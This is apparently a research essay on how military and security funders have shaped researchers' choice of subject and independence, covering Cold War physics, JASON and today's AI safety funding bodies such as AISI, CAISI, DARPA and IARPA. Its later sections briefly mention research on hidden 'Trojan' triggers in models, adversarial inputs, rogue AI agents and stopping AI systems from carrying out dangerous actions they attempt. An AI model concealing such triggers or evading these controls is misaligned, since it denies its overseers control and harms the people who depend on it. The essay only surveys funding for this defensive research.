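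Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, measured the effects of winning open and conventional competitions by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers in each, since these companies should be similar apart from the award. Winning an open competition made companies more innovative commercially and made the military more likely to adopt their technology. Winning a conventional one had no positive effect on new technology, but helped companies win more contracts from the same programme.

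Open competitions also attracted less established companies, so the result could be due to the applicants rather than the freedom to choose a topic. But in a 2021 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues found that winning a conventional competition also helped innovation when the topic was less specific. This suggests that how specific the topic is matters in itself, and supports Captain Conrad's 1946 argument that outside direction defeats the purpose of research.

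The comparison applies best to companies that narrowly won or lost, and outstanding companies may respond differently. A company might also build exactly the gauge the Air Force ordered without inventing anything that a measure of innovation would count. The outcomes measure how much useful technology companies produced, so they don't show how far the conventional topics pulled companies away from what they would otherwise have studied.

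Calls for university research often fall between the two types. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examines the wording of Defense Department calls, including some that fund basic research. It quotes a fellowship call that suggests research on neural activity could help to integrate "warfighters and future AI agents". An Army call on remote sensing with lasers mentions artillery targeting. The study argues that such calls steer academics towards military uses while describing the work as basic. The wording is good evidence of what officials wanted, but it can't show how researchers responded. Some may have changed their plans, while others may have changed only the wording of their proposals, which service officials in 1970 thought was easy to do.

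### Academics who worked for NASA

*The Effect of Government Contracting On Academic Research* (Goldfarb 2001) examines how funding from NASA's aerospace engineering programme affected academic careers. NASA is a civilian agency, but the programme resembled a military one in wanting results it could use. Goldfarb followed 221 university researchers whom the programme funded in 1981. In 1988, it still funded about 21 percent of them, or roughly 46 people.

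He also followed their publications and citations. The results suggest that staying with NASA somewhat harmed researchers' academic reputations, and that this led others to look for less restrictive funding. NASA had difficulty finding researchers who would produce the knowledge it needed.

The 79 percent attrition rate means little without the normal turnover over seven years, since grants end and people change jobs. The link to reputation is more informative. Goldfarb used a statistical model to allow for differences between the people who stayed and those who left, but no model can rule out that those who stayed were already less interested in academic prestige. If his interpretation is right, a directed programme may end up with the people whose interests suit it without changing anyone's interests.

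### Wartime contracts and the direction of invention

The largest study of a change in research direction is *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which covers OSRD, Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency. It uses the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and identifies 3,137 patented inventions that came from OSRD funding. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

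They divided the country into clusters, each one technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD money. Clusters with high and low shares grew at similar rates before 1940. But by 1960, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had 20 percent more patents, compared with pre-war levels, and by 1970 it had 30 percent more. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

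The most extreme case was communications technology in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Harvard and MIT. The county's patents in that field rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about the pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times the 1935 figure. Gross and Sampat find that neither the original contractors nor continued government research in the same places explains the general pattern. New companies started up or moved in, and the largest patent holders lost some of their share.

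These are local effects, and Gross and Sampat point out that a cluster can grow by drawing people and companies away from other places. To find out whether American invention as a whole changed direction, they compared patenting in each technology across countries. OSRD's priorities differed greatly from those of pre-war inventors. The patent class that includes radar made up 0.2 percent of American patents from 1933 to 1940, but 6.6 percent of OSRD's. In the technologies where OSRD had been most active, American patenting grew over 50 percent more after the war than British and French patenting. Within the American patent system, patents by American inventors in these technologies grew nearly 80 percent more than patents by foreign inventors. The gaps were smaller in technologies where OSRD had funded less work.

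This is good evidence that American invention turned towards electronics and communications and stayed there until at least 1970, but weaker evidence that the wartime contracts alone were responsible. Britain and France are imperfect stand-ins for an America without OSRD, because the war did far more damage there. The comparison accounts for a general slump in either country, but not for one that hit electronics especially hard. The American armed services also kept buying electronics throughout the Cold War, which would have encouraged inventors even if OSRD had never existed.

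Patents also leave out much of what historians of physics argue about. A physicist who switched from gravity to microwaves might never have filed a patent, and work on general relativity would not have produced any.

### The price of a new subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study how funding affects the direction of individual scientists' research. Scientists usually send the NIH their own ideas, but it sometimes sets aside about $2 to $3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers studied who responded to these targeted calls.

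The elasticity of research direction is how far scientists will move from their previous subject for a given increase in expected funding. Myers estimated it by measuring how much more likely scientists were to apply for a grant when it offered more money, and when its subject was closer to their earlier work. The ratio of these two effects shows how much extra money makes up for a worse match.

A computer program scored how well each call matched a scientist's work by comparing the call's text with the scientist's publications. The score was high if they shared many topics, especially rare ones. Across about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, the average chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. Money and similarity both raised that chance, but similarity mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020)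 reports that being among the closest 1 percent of scientists to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, again in monkeys, would be about as different from the Zika trial as the average new NIH proposal is from its applicant's earlier work. The two options differ in their similarity to the Zika trial by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Myers estimates that the virologist would need four times as much expected funding to find the second project as attractive as the first, even though few outsiders would call it a change of field.

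The abstract of Myers's earlier working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the extra cost as $1 million a year. If adding $1 million quadruples the original sum, that sum must be about $333,000. So a virologist who would study dengue for $333,000 a year would want about $1.33 million a year to study HIV. The starting figure is realistic, since the average award in one of Myers's samples was about $400,000 in its first year, including overheads.

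"Expected" funding means the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, so an agency could also attract people by improving their odds, but that alone would not go far enough. In another of Myers's samples, a targeted call received about 25 applications and about nine won, a success rate of roughly 37 percent. Even a guaranteed grant would therefore multiply expected funding by only 2.7.

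Scientists need more money to make larger changes in their research. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) says that they would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, far more than the NIH's common grants provide. He also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good, but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four or five years.

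The NIH therefore got some of the change it paid for, but only for a while. Most of the people who responded to its calls already worked close to the topic. Townes, similarly, had taken up microwave spectroscopy before the services paid for his research at Columbia. This suggests that whom a patron chooses to fund may matter more than whether it can persuade anyone to change subject.

Myers's estimate may be too high for an average topic. NIH staff told him that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in their programme, and those gaps may exist because scientists find the subjects unattractive. He adds that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them seem to be more productive.

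### From companies and medicine to military-funded universities

No study in this group combines a military funder, university scientists and a measure of what they chose to study:

| Study | Funder | Who received the money | Measured a change of subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Governments, with defence money as the test | Companies | No |
| Howell and colleagues | Air Force | Small companies | No |
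| Goldfarb | NASA | University researchers | No, only publications and citations |
| Gross and Sampat | OSRD, a civilian agency serving military needs | Companies and universities | Yes, through types of patent |
| Myers | NIH | Medical researchers | Yes, through the text of proposals and papers |

The results for companies carry over least well, because companies hope to sell what they develop. Howell and colleagues' finding about open topics is a partial exception, because if researchers know more than officials about which ideas are promising, that knowledge should matter at least as much in basic research as in product development. But ONR's early contracts already left the choice of problem mostly to scientists, so the finding is more relevant to programmes like Strategic Computing, which tied AI research to particular machines.

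Myers's scientists resemble Cold War physicists more closely, since both groups had specialised training and expensive equipment, but Myers's scientists had more choice of funding. A medical researcher who disliked a targeted call could apply to the NIH's much larger open competitions instead. A university physicist in 1954 had few alternatives to the defence-related agencies, and would probably have changed subject for much less money. Goldfarb's researchers could also look for less restrictive funding, which physicists in 1954 mostly couldn't do.

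Targeted calls on a given topic seldom recur, whereas ONR supported some laboratories for decades, and scientists have more reason to learn a new subject when the funding seems likely to continue. Myers also studied established scientists. A student choosing a first topic has much less to give up, and the number of American physicists grew so quickly that many of those working in the mid-1950s must have trained after the military money arrived. The services could change the mix of subjects in physics by funding students, without persuading established professors to switch.

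The difficulty of switching fields would also make such a change hard to reverse. Once a generation of scientists has specialised, its members can't easily move when the funder loses interest, as seismologists found when ARPA cut their budget in the 1970s. This may help explain why Myers found temporary effects while Gross and Sampat found lasting ones. A few million dollars for a narrow topic moves some established researchers for the length of a grant, whereas OSRD spent enough to start whole local industries, which then recruited and trained their own people.

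The records of the 1970 relevance review may allow a better test for university science, because senior officials reinstated some rejected projects and not others, partly depending on who read the file. An economist could compare what scientists on the reinstated projects and on those that stayed rejected published over the next ten years, to see whether losing military money led them to different questions. The answer would be rough, because the sample is small and officials probably reinstated the projects with the clearest military uses. But the test would cover university scientists with military funding, including some who lost it for reasons partly outside their control.

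## Which arrangements kept researchers independent of a military funder?

A physicist with an ONR contract could usually choose a problem and publish the answer, while a Sandia engineer worried about a bomb could raise the problem only with a small group of officials. Much of this difference came from the terms they worked under. Publication rights, campus rules, separate scientific review, other funders and advisory groups that chose their own members each partly protected a different aspect of researchers' independence, but most failed at some point.

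### The right to publish

Publication rights matter most when a funder dislikes the results. Seismologists outside government could dispute official claims about Soviet nuclear tests because they were free to publish. The Office of Naval Research had offered this freedom in its contracts, and in 1985 the Reagan administration made it national policy.

The new policy followed an argument about whether open American research was helping the Soviet military. In 1982 the Defense Department and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the question, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

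President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cited this finding. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The results must stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before awarding the money. An official therefore can't leave a project unclassified and later ask the scientist to hold back a paper.

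*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a Physics Today editorial from that autumn, welcomed the directive as a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers contained a loophole for new controls. The directive does leave some room for them. Agencies must periodically review their grants for possible classification, so an open project can become secret halfway through, and Congress can impose other restrictions by law.

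The definition is also a weak point, because it depends on what researchers ordinarily do with their results. A university that lets a sponsor approve papers before publication may put its own project outside the policy. The directive also doesn't affect which proposals an agency funds, so a physicist could be free to publish everything and still get no money to study gravity.

### NSDD-189 today

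The directive is still in force. The National Academies note that Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed it in 2010. COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment. In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the directive "still-current", but the firm also saw signs that the government might narrow the exemption that lets universities share open research with foreign nationals without an export licence.

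Agencies have found ways to restrict research without classifying it. One is the label "controlled unclassified information", for material that isn't secret but that the government wants to protect. The National Academies say the label has made the distinction between open and restricted research less clear. It brings back the middle category that the directive had tried to eliminate.

Other restrictions limit whom researchers can work with. The 2025 defence authorisation act bars Pentagon money from universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to AAU, another association of research universities. In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end problematic ones and report by 31 August to stay eligible for federal research money. The White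 House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published that month, also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects "where appropriate".

A scientist can obey all these rules and still publish freely. But NSDD-189 protects the "conduct" of research as well as its reporting, and conducting research includes choosing collaborators. Congress can still limit that choice, because the directive makes an exception for statutes. The directive therefore seems to protect publication fairly strongly but international collaboration much less.

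### MIT, Stanford and secret work

Universities could also refuse secret work. The protests of 1969 forced MIT and Stanford, two of the largest university defence contractors, to decide how much of it to refuse. Stuart Leslie's history of military research at the two universities ends with those protests.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, led by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, had designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. As protests grew, MIT's president appointed a panel to review the university's special laboratories. The panel recommended keeping them and shifting their work towards civilian problems. Noam Chomsky, a linguist on the panel, also wanted to keep them, because he thought the weapons work would continue anyway and people at the university could at least see it if it stayed on campus. In November 1969 protesters picketed the Instrumentation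 Laboratory until police cleared them away. The next year MIT decided to separate from the laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973.

Stanford's trustees founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946. In April 1969, students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days to protest against classified research there and against SRI's work on chemical weapons and counter-insurgency. Many of them wanted the university to take firmer control of SRI and stop the work. The trustees instead separated SRI from the university in 1970. Stanford's faculty also moved to end classified research on campus.

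Critics argue that these separations moved military work without reducing it. Both laboratories' later work supports this view. Draper's laboratory went on to design guidance for the Trident missile, and SRI remained one of ARPA's main contractors for artificial intelligence. Separation also gave students and professors less influence over the work. Something similar happened in social science when military research on foreign societies moved from universities to private firms.

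Still, a campus rule against secrecy helped even if the total amount of weapons research stayed the same. Students were less likely to write a dissertation they couldn't publish, and colleagues could check results. But such a rule could be narrow. MIT could have an open campus without giving up secret work because it kept Lincoln Laboratory, which continued to do classified research in a nearby town.

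These rules also didn't keep open military research away for long. According to Science for the People, Pentagon support for basic research fell by nearly half in real terms between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, but then recovered. In the three years from about 1976, its support for university research grew by nearly 70 percent, while its support for basic research as a whole grew by about 30 percent. By 1980 MIT and Stanford were competing with Cornell and Berkeley for shares of a $200 million Pentagon programme on integrated circuits.

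The 2026 strategy encourages closer contact again. It calls for agencies to give federally funded researchers more opportunities to meet national-security officials, "including at classified levels where appropriate", to speed up security clearances, and to reduce unnecessary classification. A university with a rule against secret projects could easily accept less classification, but it would have to decide whether the rule covers a professor's classified briefings.

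### Keeping scientific and military judgement apart

The National Academy of Sciences refused to judge whether projects were militarily relevant under the Mansfield Amendment. This protected its reputation, since physicists who lost contracts could not blame the Academy. But it did not help the scientists whose projects were in doubt, because Pentagon officials made the decisions instead.

The Academy's good opinion helped keep the Army's mathematicians funded for years, but it could not save some of their projects once officials began to ask about military uses. Separate scientific review can stop a funder from passing off weak research as good, but the funder can still refuse to pay for good research.

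The Corson study better shows how separation can help. The Defense Department helped sponsor it, yet the Academy's panel found little reason to blame universities for Soviet gains, and the White House used the finding to limit controls on research. Where technology had leaked was a factual question, so the Academy could answer it without adopting the Pentagon's priorities.

### Did military officials give more freedom?

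Some scientists thought a good military programme officer protected their independence better than any formal safeguard. The officer could approve an odd idea on his own authority, while a civilian agency that used peer review needed the approval of other specialists in the field. Charles Townes might have lost his funding for the maser if the Columbia colleagues who doubted it had reviewed his grant.

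This argument is plausible because civilian agencies such as NASA and the AEC have a mixed record. But sometimes military officers gave more freedom simply because they had more money, as when the Air Force funded astrophysics projects that NSF couldn't afford.

This freedom also depended on who held the job and how closely that person's superiors read the files. Navy physicists lost projects when senior officials began reading the files in 1970, and ARPA's AI laboratories lost much of their independence when George Heilmeier became the agency's director. An officer's discretion also mostly helped people the officer already trusted, so a young researcher at a less favoured university might have done better in an open competition.

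### A second funder

A researcher with other options can refuse a funder's demands. Researchers often had none, including most university physicists in the early 1950s and Gofman when the AEC threatened his funding.

Two funders of the same research are not always independent of each other. In 1981 Science for the People described an $8.9 million NSF grant for microelectronics at Berkeley that was available only as part of a joint project with a $7.9 million DARPA contract. If DARPA had lost interest, Berkeley could have lost the NSF grant too.

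JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence and other technical problems, was more successful at staying independent. About 20 physicists formed it in 1960, and it has always chosen its own members. They hold top-secret clearances and meet in California for six weeks each summer to answer questions from several agencies (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*).

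In late 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided they didn't meet its standards, so DARPA cancelled JASON's $1.5 million contract. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that DARPA called the group too focused on physics, while several members thought the agency wanted some control over JASON's agenda. Other agencies were expected to bring JASON's annual budget to about $3.5 million, but their money had to pass through a contract like DARPA's. Within months a more senior Pentagon office provided a new contract and new money, and JASON kept control of its membership.

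The members could refuse partly because most had university jobs. DARPA may also have been right about physics, since even in 2011 half of the members were physicists. Only a tenth were women. A group that chooses its own members can keep out a funder's allies, but it may also be slow to admit people unlike those already in it.

### JASON loses its contract again

In 2011 Finkbeiner thought JASON's position seemed secure. On 28 March 2019, three days before JASON's five-year contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one and offered to pay for a single study instead. Any government agency could order a study by adding a task to the old contract, so the decision also threatened JASON's work for other agencies. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official who understood the contract in detail but did not know why the Pentagon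 had ended it. A spokesperson told Defense News that JASON might still get later work, such as a study of electronic warfare (*Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019).

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, already had studies under way with JASON. It gave JASON a short contract that ran to the end of January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Exchange Monitor noted that other agencies couldn't use this contract, so the second funder kept JASON open but didn't restore the range of its work.

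Congress did more to restore JASON. In December 2019 it directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, and expected a different office to manage it, FAS (2019) reported. *JASON Abides* (FAS, 2020) reports that the Pentagon then requested no money for the group for fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for overheads. In February 2021 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $47 million with MITRE, a non-profit company that had long managed JASON's affairs. Several agencies could then use JASON again.

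That contract's ordering period was due to end on 27 August 2026, according to HigherGov's procurement database entry *HQ003421D0010*. A separate support order runs to the end of February 2027 (HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010 HQ003426FE078*, 2026). In May the Pentagon asked other non-profit and university-affiliated research centres whether they wanted to take over managing JASON. JASON has survived two attempts to cut it off, but both times it needed powerful supporters in government.

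### What self-selection protected

JASON has told its sponsors things they may not have wanted to hear. It found that an electric rail gun could not be made small enough for a tank without "too many miracles", and the Pentagon ended the Army's programme. It charged $20,000 for a study that found fatal flaws in a proposed "hafnium bomb", and Congress stopped the work. The man who hired JASON, quoted in POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, said this saved at least tens of millions of dollars. A 1995 JASON study concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, which helped President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

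These examples are probably a flattering sample, because half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified and JASON doesn't formally track what happens to them. Although JASON controls who writes its reports, it usually doesn't control who reads them, and sponsors can withhold even unclassified ones. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON report on crop production, although nothing in it was secret.

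Choosing its own members protected JASON's answers better than it protected its choice of problems, since the sponsors also bring the questions and JASON stays out of policy. During the Vietnam War its members helped to create the "electronic battlefield", a plan to use sensors against enemy forces. Science for the People complained that even members who criticised a weapon tended to accept the military's larger aims. It cited the physicist Richard Garwin, who attacked a plan for land-based MX missiles and proposed putting them on small submarines instead.

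When the Pentagon picks its own advisers, it can choose people whose companies sell to it. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich. Musk runs SpaceX and Luckey co-founded the weapons company Anduril, and both firms sell to the Pentagon. WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026) reports that MITRE will be responsible for the analysis and that the department has promised safeguards against conflicts of interest. MITRE has also managed JASON's studies, but JASON's scientists chose their own members.

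## How does security money reach AI safety research today?

Most traceable government funding for AI safety research comes from civilian institutes with a national-security mandate, rather than from the armed services that paid for Cold War physics. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and gives grants. Its American counterpart tests models but seems to have no comparable grant programme. Military and intelligence agencies also fund research on making AI reliable and hard to attack, but there is no public total of their spending.

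| Body | Kind | Parent | Part in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Civilian, security mandate | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models, does research, gives grants |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) | Civilian, security mandate | Commerce Department | Tests models, develops standards |
| DARPA (US) | Military | Defense Department | Pays for research on reliable and secure AI |
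| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, IARPA (US) | Intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Pays for research on secure AI |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (UK) | Civilian, no security mandate | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Pays for research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Task force led by the intelligence director | White House | Advises the President |

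### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's stated mission still refers to safety. According to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, the mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are.

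AISI tests the most powerful models before companies release them, but it has no direct regulatory powers. It is a civilian body with close links to British intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

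Two comparisons with CAISI suggest that AISI's annual budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. An Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not say how many years the money covers. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the same budget, of which AISI gets about 29 percent. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Much of this pays for using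 AI to defend against other threats rather than for studying whether AI itself is safe. Another £40 million will set up a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

### Terms of the British grants

AISI's largest grant programme funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

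The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and applicants have to address one of them. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The wording refers to security, but the questions are broad, and people who worried about alignment were already asking both before governments funded alignment research.

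AISI does not pay for all of this itself. The other funders include:

- Canadian and Australian government bodies, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences

OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, a report on a grant-finding company's website. That is about a fifth of the first round. A researcher with an award from a government institute can therefore be using money from a company whose models the project studies.

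The smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and other misuse. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country can apply. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants first send an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then usually spend about two weeks revising the full application with a research sponsor from AISI's staff. AISI decides within four weeks of receiving it.

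AISI staff can therefore influence a project before anyone approves it. Their suggestions may improve a proposal from someone who knows little about AI testing, and the fund accepts ideas outside AISI's priorities. But an applicant who needs the money has good reason to accept what the staff suggest.

The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. It makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. These terms are stricter than those of ONR's early contracts, which allowed advance payments and asked only for a contractor's best efforts. Payment in arrears also favours institutions that can cover salaries while they wait.

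Recipients must send progress reports and attend regular meetings. AISI's public summary of their duties does not mention clearing papers with the institute before publication, but the grant agreement could still require it. A funder might reasonably want to delay a paper that explained how to break a model's safeguards.

AISI has also given 20 grants for research on how AI could disrupt systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. It had expected to reopen applications for alignment grants in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

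### The American testing centre

The US centre also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards.

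In late September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so the new name does not by itself change what the centre works on.

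In March, NIST (2026) listed five aims for CAISI: to promote AI adoption at home, help American AI abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. None specifically mentions AI systems acting against human intentions. But CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, so the center's research may be broader than the list.

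Estimates of CAISI's budget differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million to spend over two years, bringing its annual total to about $15 million. NIST (2026) has requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, which would still be about a third of AISI's current budget. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

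In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, though CAISI continued testing at least into July. In August Congress began asking why publication had stopped. Outsiders can see more of AISI's work. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The difference may be due to AISI's larger staff as well as CAISI's limits on publication.

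The centre's independence is also in doubt. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days in the job, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither report describes anyone changing a test result.

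Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding faults in American products. The AEC had a similar conflict when it promoted nuclear power while studying radiation. Moving CAISI to the War Department would avoid that conflict but put a civilian testing centre under a department that buys AI for military use.

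### DARPA, IARPA and ARIA

DARPA and IARPA mostly fund safety-related work as research on robustness and security. DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019, paid for defences against inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system, such as a pattern that makes a camera misidentify an object. IARPA's TrojAI programme studied how to find "Trojans", hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave on a particular input. NIST ran tests for TrojAI, so civilian scientists helped judge research that an intelligence agency paid for.

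Whether this counts as AI safety research depends on the definition. A method for finding hidden triggers could help anyone who worries that a model conceals harmful behaviour, while a defence against misleading camouflage mainly helps someone operating cameras on a battlefield. Both prevent failures, but only the first has much to do with AI acting against human intentions.

The Pentagon's public priorities for AI are mostly about using it. Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* reports that the Pentagon named six critical technology areas in November 2025 and in January announced a plan to become an "AI-first" force. Its central AI office supports systems for targeting and logistics. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence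 Office* (2026). Its existing programmes continued unchanged.

Publication terms at DARPA and IARPA vary between contracts. Under NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, a university team doing unclassified fundamental research should normally be able to publish, while a team testing a weapon already in use probably could not. IARPA's budget is secret and DARPA's has no single line for AI safety, so no one can add up either agency's contribution from public accounts.

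ARIA was modelled on DARPA, but it is a civilian agency and does not have to serve defence. In 2024 it began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to describe mathematically what an AI system might do in a particular setting, then prove that it would stay within agreed limits. I count this as civilian science funding. But ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, so some of its money reaches researchers through AISI, a security institute.

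### Does the Super Intelligence Force fund research?

The Super Intelligence Force does not appear to fund or direct research. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026) says the force will not operate as an AI research laboratory. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them.

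Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that, under the group's charter, members will review how companies report breaches and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the group had begun work and was telling AI companies to report incidents.

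The group could still affect research through its report, which is due around February 2027 and may recommend which agency should study which risks. The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Who controls access to restricted models?

Some safety research requires access to models that companies have not released or have restricted. An access intermediary is an institution that decides which outside researchers may study these models and on what terms. If it also awards grants, it controls both researchers' funding and the tools they need, much as the Navy did when it funded oceanographers and their ships.

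AISI comes closest to this position. It awards grants, and its own staff have "priority access to top models". It can give alignment researchers cloud computing and API credits, which pay for using a model over the internet. But these credits usually buy access to models that a company already sells, and AISI's public grant terms do not guarantee access to unreleased ones. Grant-holders might get more access by working with AISI's testers, but the company would probably have to agree too. AISI therefore controls both money and access for its own researchers, but only partly for the people it funds.

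CAISI has access to models through voluntary agreements with companies, but it does not have a large grant programme. The Commerce Department can affect access much more directly. In 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, though CAISI had little influence over the decision. Such a block can stop a research project even if its funding comes from elsewhere.

Companies still control most of the access to AI models. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies set the prices. But if the companies withdrew the credits, the lab could not easily replace them with cash.

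### What share of the money comes from security bodies?

No complete accounts exist for AI safety funding, so any estimate depends heavily on assumptions. The figures for AISI and CAISI come from the budgets above. The figures for companies and philanthropy are my assumptions:

| Source | Low, per year | High, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $80 million | $90 million | Comparisons with CAISI |
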